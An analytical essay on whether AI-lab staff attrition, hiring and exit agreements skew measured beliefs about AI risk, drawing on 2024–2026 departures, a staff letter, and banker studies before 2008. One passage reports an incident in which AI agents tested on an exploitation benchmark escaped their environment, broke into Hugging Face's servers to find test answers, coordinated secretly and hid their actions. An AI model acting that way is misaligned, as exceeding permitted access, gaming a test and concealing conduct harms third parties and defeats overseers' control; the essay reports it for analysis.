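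The reader was right to ask for a comparison, but these percentages are not departure rates. Chatbots tend to name famous people, and leaving OpenAI to found a rival makes people famous. Without a starting date, the answers can also include people who left years earlier. If each list had ten names, the difference between 60% and 70% would be one person.

Other figures are a bit more informative. Obsolete looked up 29 people who co-wrote one of four papers with Brundage in 2019 and 2020 while working at OpenAI, and found five still there. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, counts three of eleven founders still at the company. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many people would leave in eight months, roughly the period Kokotajlo described, if departures happened at a steady rate.

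| Group | Share who left | Period | Equivalent over eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 47% | About 8 months | 47% |
| OpenAI staff (SignalFire) | 33% | 2 years | 12% |
| Co-authors of the four papers | 83% | About 5 years | 21% |
| OpenAI's founders | 73% | Almost 9 years | 9% |

At SignalFire's rate, about four of the 30 safety staff would have left in eight months, and at the co-authors' rate, about six. Even if each person had a one in four chance of leaving, the probability of 14 or more leaving would be less than 1%. So Kokotajlo's group seems to have lost people unusually fast, unless his figures are far off.

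That calculation assumes that people decided independently, which is unrealistic. Sutskever and Leike left together, and OpenAI then broke up their team, which may have pushed others out. When a company closes a team, many of its members will probably leave, whatever they think about risk. People also noticed this group because so many of its members had left, and in any company, the team that loses the largest share of its members will look unusual compared with the average.

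The comparison groups aren't ideal either. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote some of the papers, left to start Anthropic, so the groups partly consist of people from an earlier wave of safety departures. Senior people outside safety left as well. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, resigned on the same day in September 2024. Altman described their departures as amicable and uncoordinated.

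A better test would list everyone doing safety or capabilities research at OpenAI in January 2024 and compare the share of each group that had left by August, allowing for seniority. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. A higher departure rate among safety staff would still be evidence only about roles. To show selection on beliefs, researchers would also need to know whether the more worried people within each role were more likely to leave.

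### How exit agreements limited what leavers could say

Leavers' public statements are also an unreliable guide to why they left. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. According to her account, which Willison quotes, even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

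Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He said this meant giving up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, and the confidentiality agreement from when he was hired still restricted what he could say. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. Some had gone on to work in AI policy or to test AI systems for safety.

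In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported that leaked documents with his and other executives' signatures cast doubt on his statement. Business Insider reported that one of the documents dated from April 2023, and quoted an employment lawyer who called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

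OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that this freed a majority of past employees, with an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. The LessWrong post counted only five people who had publicly confirmed their release. One former employee said others might be silent because OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on revealing that it existed.

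The terms could distort a count of people's reasons for leaving, much as non-response distorts a survey. Suppose ten people leave because of safety and ten for other reasons. If everyone in the second group says why they left but only two in the first dare to, safety will seem to account for a sixth of the departures when it accounts for half. Sutskever praised OpenAI nine days before the company withdrew the terms. His praise may have been sincere, but outsiders can't tell whether he felt free to say anything else.

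The clause may not have been the main reason people stayed quiet. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a former employee who had signed said the threat of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. This person thought other things mattered more: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over researchers, and a wish to be seen as a neutral expert. All of these remained after 23 May. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, argued that the post had interpreted one part of the agreement too broadly.

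On 4 June, Hilton and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024)*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to let staff voice those concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws focus on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. According to The Decoder, OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and had recently formed its safety and security committee, which included Altman.

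Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former ones, even though OpenAI had withdrawn the non-disparagement terms twelve days earlier. So at least a few worried people had stayed at the company, and colleagues who agreed with them may have been afraid to sign. The signatories warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction, but they didn't say how likely they thought that was.

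## Resignations and the staff letter of 2026

Public statements by AI company staff seemed to show growing worry about AI in 2026. More than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow AI development down, and a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If the people most worried about AI keep leaving, the remaining staff should instead become calmer each year.

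The 2024 exits could hardly have affected the average risk estimate among OpenAI staff by 2026. The company had 1,700 employees in October 2024, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of 10,473 people who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026. If that is roughly right, more than four fifths of the staff had arrived since the exits. If the 14 safety researchers who left in 2024 had all stayed, and had put the risk 30 points higher than everyone else, they would have raised the 2026 average by 0.04 points. Staff beliefs in 2026 depended far more on who had joined since the exits and on what everyone had seen.

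### Who left, and the reasons they gave

| Person | Employer and work | Departure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, safeguards research | Resigned, February | A world "in peril" from several crises, including AI; wanted to write and study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research | Resigned, February | Advertisements in ChatGPT |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, alignment | Resigned, July | Google's contract with the Pentagon |
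| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, research infrastructure | Resigned, around late August | Doubted that Anthropic's existence made the world better |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining | Resigned, September | Companies were racing to build AI that improves itself |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety | Dismissed, around the start of October | Mishandling sensitive information, according to OpenAI |

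Of these eight people, only Coxon clearly left because he thought AI might kill everyone. Sharma mentioned AI alongside bioweapons and other dangers. Hitzig resigned that same week, as OpenAI began testing advertisements, so she doesn't belong in a count of people who left over catastrophic risk.

Turner is harder to classify. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he left because he thought the Pentagon deal had no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes mass surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. Turner also worries about AI agents that break into real businesses unasked, but he didn't give that as his reason for leaving.

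OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team during the year. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, and Johannes Heidecke, who had led the company's safety systems work, both left over the summer. Their departures affect who has a say in the company's decisions, but they don't show that either was more worried about risk than the colleagues who stayed.

Coxon's resignation drew by far the most attention. He had spent three years in a capabilities role, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates his announcement to Tuesday, which was 8 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026) gives 9 September, probably because it was already Wednesday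 in other time zones.

He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that none of his equity would vest until six. TechSpot (2026) dates his move from OpenAI to July, which would mean he had been at Anthropic for only two months. Either way, he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would lose money if his warnings hurt the industry, which makes them a little more credible.

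Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He published his reasons for quitting in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) in late November, about three months after he left. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself and by pressuring OpenAI and Google. He also thinks the company's hostile view of rivals and of China has held back cooperation.

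A count of safety staff, like the one Kokotajlo made in 2024, would have missed both men. It is also unclear whether either was more worried than the colleagues he left. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well, and Zarkesh's complaint was about the company's strategy. If they left because they disagreed about what to do, their beliefs about risk may have been typical, in which case their exits didn't change the average.

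### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni the week before. In a statement, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

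The three fired researchers dispute their dismissals. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated one of the company's security incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also deny leaking material to The Information, a news site, and Wang says she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

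In the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds OpenAI's reasons for firing the three researchers weak, since each heard a different one in meetings held at the same time. He also cites later Wall Street Journal reporting that traced the firings to a leak investigation. OpenAI says the breach went beyond what the three have described but won't give details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

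The reason people leave makes no difference to the average belief about risk among OpenAI's staff, just as it made none when the company fired Aschenbrenner. It matters more for interpreting what the remaining staff say. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI's staff may sound calmer after October without being any less worried.

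### What the resignations did to the averages

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so Sharma, Zarkesh and Coxon together made up less than 0.06% of staff. Even if all three had put the risk 50 points higher than everyone else did, their exits would have lowered the company's mean estimate by about 0.03 points. If each remaining employee had raised their estimate by one point over the year, the mean would have risen about 35 times as much as the resignations lowered it.

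People who leave quietly could matter more than those who resign publicly. At the retention rate SignalFire measured, Anthropic loses about 11% of its staff a year, which means hundreds of departures that newspapers don't report. If these people put the risk five points higher than the stayers do, their leaving would lower the mean by about half a point, and if they put it five points lower, the mean would rise by the same amount. Nobody has published data on whether leavers' estimates are higher or lower. The famous cases can't settle this, because people who leave for more pay or a shorter commute don't announce it publicly.

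### What the people who stayed said

Some of Coxon's former colleagues quickly agreed with him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up post that Financial Express (2026) reproduces, he added that the risk from present models is low and that his concern was superintelligence that might come from AI systems improving themselves.

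Hubinger's figure covers only human extinction within ten years. The published researchers in Grace's surveys gave a median of 10% in 2024 for a broader outcome with no deadline, so he is probably more worried than the typical respondent. But he leads a safety team, and one safety researcher's estimate can't show what 5,300 people think.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a survey of all staff would understate how worried the most influential people are. Public statements could also mislead, because most of Anthropic's staff are recent recruits. If recruits are calmer than senior staff, average concern at the company could fall while its best-known researchers sound more and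 more alarmed.

A New York Times report, republished by The Irish Times, gives the most detailed account of the mood among other staff. It relies on a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Six of the sources said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies should slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all".

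People who talk to reporters about AI risk are likely to be worried about it, and so are the members of their group chats. A dozen of them can show that worried people remained at all four companies, which refutes the strongest form of the attrition argument, that all worried employees leave. But because this sample is probably skewed toward worried people, it can't be used to estimate whether they make up 5% of the staff or 50%.

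Some readers suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing and frightening technology can sound valuable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that prominent figures had given similar odds for years, including Dario Amodei, who said 25%. It also notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Hubinger's "more than 10%" may therefore be more a way of saying that the risk is far too high to ignore than a calculation.

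### What the letter asked for

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), dates from late July, six weeks before Coxon resigned. In it, employees of the leading AI companies warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

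They had in mind technical and political tools that would let companies and governments agree on a pace and keep to it, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can want the option without contradiction, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

The letter had 1,171 names in an early version, 1,224 about a day after publication and 1,386 by September. This growth isn't evidence of growing worry, because names accumulate as more people hear about a letter, and signatories who become less worried rarely ask the organisers to remove their names.

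Signatories also held widely different beliefs. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes further disagreements. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

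People could sign the letter without giving a probability or endorsing any particular view of the risks, so the signatures can't show how frightened they were. Gao and Sawyer could give probabilities 50 percentage points apart and still appear on the same list. thezvi praises the wording for not requiring agreement about the risks, but he also concludes from the letter that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next.

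### Signatures by company

In a count quoted by thezvi, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each of three companies on 28 July by the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

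The headcounts are rough. LinkedIn's July figure for Anthropic probably includes some people who had left or never worked there, because it is higher than the 5,300 employees Anthropic reported for the end of September, even though the company was growing fast. Anthropic's share would be 10.3% if calculated from 5,300 employees. The DeepMind row may be further off because its signatures include people who gave their employer only as Google, some of whom may work in other parts of the company. OpenAI's total had reached 394 by October, or 3.8% of its LinkedIn figure, according to Korbak and colleagues.

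Anthropic employees were thus about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of the two workforces. The gap fits the idea that Anthropic attracts more worried people, but two other differences could also produce it.

The mix of jobs could explain part of the gap between the share of staff who signed at Anthropic and at OpenAI. Suppose that only researchers signed, and that they made up 30% of Anthropic's staff but 15% of OpenAI's. Then 33% of Anthropic's researchers would have signed, compared with 22% of OpenAI's, and the gap would shrink from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5.

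The other is how comfortable people felt about signing. Suppose 30% of the staff at each company were worried. If 30% of the worried staff and 1% of the rest signed at Anthropic, the total would be 9.7%. If 10% of the worried staff and 0.5% of the rest signed at OpenAI, it would be 3.4%. These totals are close to the real figures, even though the example assumes the same level of worry at both companies. Both companies endorsed the letter, but Amodei and several other Anthropic founders also signed it, while thezvi's list of leading OpenAI signatories doesn't include Sam Altman.

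The low share of staff who signed doesn't show that the rest were unworried, either. In Grace's 2024 survey, 26% of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or something comparable at 25% or more. If staff at these three companies had the same views, about 6,800 of them would be that worried, over six times the number who signed. The letter therefore doesn't show how worried company staff are compared with outside researchers. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on well-known people. If so, many employees may never have been seriously invited to sign.

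Employees did begin to speak more openly. In June 2024, the four signatories of *A Right to Warn* who still worked at OpenAI were all anonymous. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter about the dangers of their own work. The two letters are not fully comparable, since the earlier one criticised the companies and the later one had their support. Still, a worried employee in 2026 could easily find out that colleagues shared their concerns.

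### Did people change their minds?

An incident in July gave staff a reason to act. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws, with some of the models' usual refusals reduced. According to The Decoder, the models found an unknown flaw in a piece of network software, gave themselves extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have solutions to the benchmark, and broke into its servers. Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated in secret, that about 700 of them took part, and that many tried to hide what they had done.

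How far this should move someone depends on how much likelier such an incident is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If it is k times as likely, Bayes' rule says that a person who put the risk at p should now put it at

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With k = 1.5, someone who started at 10% moves to 14%, and someone who started at 30% moves to 39%. If everyone at a company started at 10% and reasoned this way, the company's average would rise by four points, more than a hundred times the effect of the three Anthropic resignations. If they started from different estimates, the spread between them would also grow.

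But k could easily be close to 1. People who already expected AI agents to escape from a test learned little when some did. A sceptic might even lower their estimate of the risk, because the agents were looking for test answers rather than power, and people noticed within days.

Several employees described changes in their own views or feelings. Coxon said incidents like this one had increased his concern, though he called his decision to leave "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. Nine people told The New York Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met after the hack to discuss what to do, and that many agreed companies were building AI too quickly. Roy Bahat, an investor, said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed now sounded terrified.

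The pace of AI research worried people too. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote beneath the letter that recent progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Hubinger said self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Surprises like these could make someone think the risk is higher, even if their view of how dangerous superintelligence would be hasn't changed, because they now expect it sooner and see less time to prepare.

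The letter is weaker evidence that the hack changed minds. It appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but gathering over a thousand signatures across rival companies probably took longer. Its text concerns automated research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own research on AI self-improvement from the month before.

### Concern that people had kept to themselves

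Alternatively, staff may have been worried for years and only then started saying so. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express their fears in private. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, thinks people kept quiet because they feared seeming alarmist.

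Many employees can start speaking out like this without any change in their beliefs. Suppose ten worried employees will each speak out only after enough other people have. The first needs to hear one person, the second needs two, and so on up to ten. All ten stay silent until someone else resigns, then they all speak within days, and the company suddenly seems more fearful.

The Anthropic group chat fits this pattern well, as does Hubinger's posting within hours. Coxon's exit seems to have made the remaining critics more outspoken, at least for a while, which complicates Hirschman's worry that easy exit deprives an organisation of its critics. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, then announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. Wiblin argues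 that such pressure works partly because companies fear losing staff and recruits who come to see them as the bad guys.

Researchers would need estimates from the same people before and after July to distinguish this explanation from a change of mind. Few such estimates exist, even for Amodei, the most quoted person in the industry. When Axios reported on the debate in September 2026, it cited the 25% he had given the year before.

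My best reading of the statements would put much weight on both explanations for different people.

Senior safety researchers had probably held their views for a long time, while engineers who had never seen an AI agent attack a real company had more reason to revise theirs.

### Did the companies hire more worried people?

Hiring also raised the level of worry in some cases, as the dismissed OpenAI researchers show. All three were working on AI safety before they joined. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Wang also says she coined the term "pacing", which the letter made popular. Hiring them replaced some of the expertise OpenAI had lost in 2024, but the company lost part of it again when it dismissed them.

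Zarkesh believes Anthropic selects for altruistic people, which was much of what drew him there. Coxon moved from OpenAI because he believed in Anthropic's approach to safety, according to Financial Express. Recruits like him raise a company's average commitment to safety, but he left within months.

Other recruits gave different reasons for joining. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected the next few years of work on language models to be "especially formative" and wanted to get back to research. He may also be worried about AI, but he didn't give that as his reason.

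Hiring is a poor explanation for the sudden rise in public concern between July and September, because the staff can't have changed that much in two months. But it could explain why so many people were already willing to sign or speak. Marks's remark about seniority is slight evidence against this, since most recruits are presumably junior, though some of the most senior people are also recent arrivals.

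### Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but race anyway because they believe nobody else would act responsibly.

He knew OpenAI far better, having spent most of his three years in the industry there and only a few months at Anthropic. He had also chosen to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, so he probably thought less of OpenAI's attitude to safety before he could compare the two companies. The signature counts are consistent with his claim, with the caveats above. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety. This is also consistent with his claim, but it is only a plaintiff's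 allegation.

OpenAI's leaders talk as if they understand the stakes. Days before Coxon resigned, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman told employees that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Even the researchers OpenAI fired wrote that, until the firings, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This doesn't directly contradict Coxon, because he said "many" and the company has thousands of employees. On the day of his post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

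Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic had recently announced measures to put safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflict. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to do so.

Coxon also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh develops this point, arguing that Anthropic's case for building frontier models depends on its rivals being less trustworthy. The more charitably its staff think of those rivals, the harder their own work is to defend, which he thinks gives them a motive to stay pessimistic about the rivals. A survey of beliefs about AI risk would miss this pressure because it acts on beliefs about other companies rather than AI.

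He says he recognised how far he had reasoned this way only after he left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. This could be socialisation wearing off or, equally, new socialisation, because his new contacts had their own views and he chose whom to talk to. Either way, a survey of Anthropic's staff would miss the change because it happened after he left.

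### Worried people who gained influence

The day after Coxon's post, Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. Axios quotes him as expecting that humanity would "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, in which case most people could die. This belief is conditional on someone building superintelligence that way, and the quote doesn't include his estimate of how likely that is, so it can't be averaged with Hubinger's 10%.

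The new director isn't an employee, so his arrival didn't change the average belief about risk among staff. But the board can dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI had lost three safety-focused directors after the crisis of 2023. His appointment may affect the company's decisions more than the loss of a worried researcher, if the other directors listen to him, though they can outvote him.

Anthropic changed its mix of roles as well. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that two weeks after its stock market listing, the company postponed training its next generation of models from November to January. It also moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects. Average concern about risk among its safety staff will fall if the newcomers are less worried than the people already there.

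The employees seem to have moved because the company wanted more safety work, rather than because each of them asked to. Surveying them before and after the move would therefore help show whether safety work makes people more worried.

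## Banks before 2008: who joined, who was promoted and who was removed

Economists know more about how bankers get their jobs and form their views than anyone yet knows about AI researchers. They have studied what bankers bought with their own money, tested the honesty of students before their first job in finance, and compared the honesty of bankers who had just been thinking about work with that of bankers who hadn't. Only the purchases come close to measuring beliefs about risk.

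### What bankers did with their own homes

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%, and the losses set off a worldwide financial crisis. The US commission that investigated the crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" before it began. The people running the securitisation business either recognised the danger and sold investors products they expected to fail, or missed it despite being among the best-informed people in the country.

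*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether bankers expected a crash by looking at how they bought and sold their own homes. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, and bonuses don't reward people for losing money on their own house. Someone who expected a crash should have sold, or at least put off buying a second home. The researchers picked 400 middle managers, mostly vice-presidents and managing directors, from the list of people registered for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They used public records to trace each person's homes from 2000 to 2010.

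Other well-paid Americans were buying houses too, so the researchers also traced two comparison groups of 400 people each. The first was analysts who covered the shares of large companies other than homebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses, but had no special knowledge of housing. The second was lawyers who didn't specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners in each year of the boom.

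| Transaction | Year | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one | 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| | 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| | 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Over the three years, the managers made about 29 of these purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 22 for the analysts and 20 for the lawyers, and they sold slightly less. Once the researchers adjusted for age and for who already owned several homes, only the 2005 gap with the analysts was clearly too large to be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that the managers weren't cautious than that they were unusually optimistic.

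Compared with keeping the homes they owned in 2000, the managers' buying and selling also cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did. Managers who issued mortgage securities did six points worse than those who bought them for investors, even though the issuers might seem the most likely to have known the truth.

Bonuses could also explain the managers' purchases, because a person with a sudden windfall might buy a holiday home while fearing that its price will drop. The managers' average recorded income at purchase rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, against 16% for the analysts. But the managers apparently expected their pay to last. People who expected it to fall would have bought cheaper homes relative to their income, whereas the managers' homes cost 3.2 times their income on average before the boom and 3.4 times during it. In 2007 and 2008 they sold many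 of the homes they had bought in the boom, but they seem to have done so more because they lost their jobs than because they foresaw the downturn.

This evidence suggests that the managers were sincerely optimistic about house prices. It doesn't clear them of all deception, because people in the business called their own products garbage in emails that later came out in lawsuits. Someone could know that a particular borrower would never repay and still think the loan was safe, if they expected rising prices to let the borrower sell the house or refinance. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't isolate beliefs about subprime loans, which went to the riskiest borrowers. They also couldn't see whether managers protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housing shares.

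An average can also hide a worried minority. If a tenth of the managers had foreseen the crash and bought nothing, while the other nine tenths bought at the rate in the table, the figure for 2005 would have dropped from 12.1 to 10.9. A sample of 400 is too small to detect that difference. So the commission may have been right about the warnings, even if most of the people trading the securities never heard them.

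### Hired as optimists, or made into them?

The home purchases don't show whether banks hired people who already trusted in rising prices or whether the work persuaded them. In 2000 the managers bought second homes and more expensive homes at almost the same rate as the analysts and lawyers, and a gap opened only later, which suggests that people became optimistic on the job. But the researchers knew only who was in the business in 2006, and some of those people may not have been in it in 2000. People already inclined to trust a boom would also have behaved like everyone else until one began.

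Cheng and colleagues also drew their sample only from people who were still in the industry at the start of 2006. A manager who grew alarmed in 2004 and left the industry would not be in it, so the study can't show what people who had already left believed.

Pay could also have shaped what people believed. A trader whose bonus depends on the boom has a motive to think it will continue, and Cheng and colleagues note that their tests can't separate this motive from other reasons for missing the danger.

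### Students before their first job in finance

Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry*, tested 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt, Germany's financial centre, before they started their careers. In 2013 the students rated how much they would like to work in various industries, from 1 ("certainly not") to 7 ("definitively"). They then played a trust game, in which one player can send up to €8 to another. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to give back. The share returned measures the second player's trustworthiness, because nothing obliges them to return anything.

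More than six years later, the researchers contacted the students again and learned the first permanent job of 221 of them.

| Group | Average share returned in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Little interest in finance | 24.4% |
| Medium interest | 21.5% |
| High interest | 16.6% |
| First job outside finance | 22.7% |
| First job in finance | 14.8% |

Recruits picked at random from the 221 students would have returned about 20% on average. Those whom financial firms actually hired had returned about five percentage points less, before they were hired. Earlier internships can't explain the difference, because among students who had never worked in finance when they played the game, the gap between those who later took finance jobs and those who didn't was even wider, at 12 percentage points.

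The study provides less evidence about whether employers or the students themselves did the selecting. Of the 83 students most eager to work in finance, the 46 who got a first job there had returned 11.7% in the game, while the 37 who ended up elsewhere had returned 20.8%. Gill and colleagues conclude that the job market doesn't screen out less trustworthy candidates and may even favour them. But employers can't see how applicants played the game, so they would have to be favouring a related trait, such as ruthlessness in interviews. The more trustworthy students may instead have lost interest in finance and applied for other jobs.

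The gap is also modest compared with the differences between individuals. Whether someone took a finance job accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much people returned, so both groups included many generous and many selfish students. The working paper's abstract called future finance workers less trustworthy. The abstract of the published version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, uses the more cautious wording that they "behave in" a less trustworthy manner. It also reports that students keen on finance were less willing to cooperate.

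The students also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Those most interested in finance averaged 5.9, compared with 4.4 for those least interested. But those who went on to work in finance averaged 5.6 and the others 5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Willingness to take risks seems to have drawn students towards finance without much affecting who ended up working there. It also differs from beliefs about risk, because people can agree on the odds and still differ in how willing they are to take the risk.

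### Reminding bankers of their job

Michel Maréchal, an economist quoted in Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, wanted to know whether bank culture makes employees dishonest or whether dishonest people choose to work in banks. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. They asked half of them about their work and the other half about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and reported the results, knowing they could earn up to $200 by lying. Nobody could identify individual liars, but a group that reports far more than half winning tosses must include some.

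Bankers who had answered questions about their work cheated significantly more than those who had answered questions about their leisure, who were honest on average. Among 133 people from other industries, answering questions about work had no such effect. The researchers concluded that the norms of the bankers' workplace tolerated dishonesty, and that the bankers themselves weren't dishonest people.

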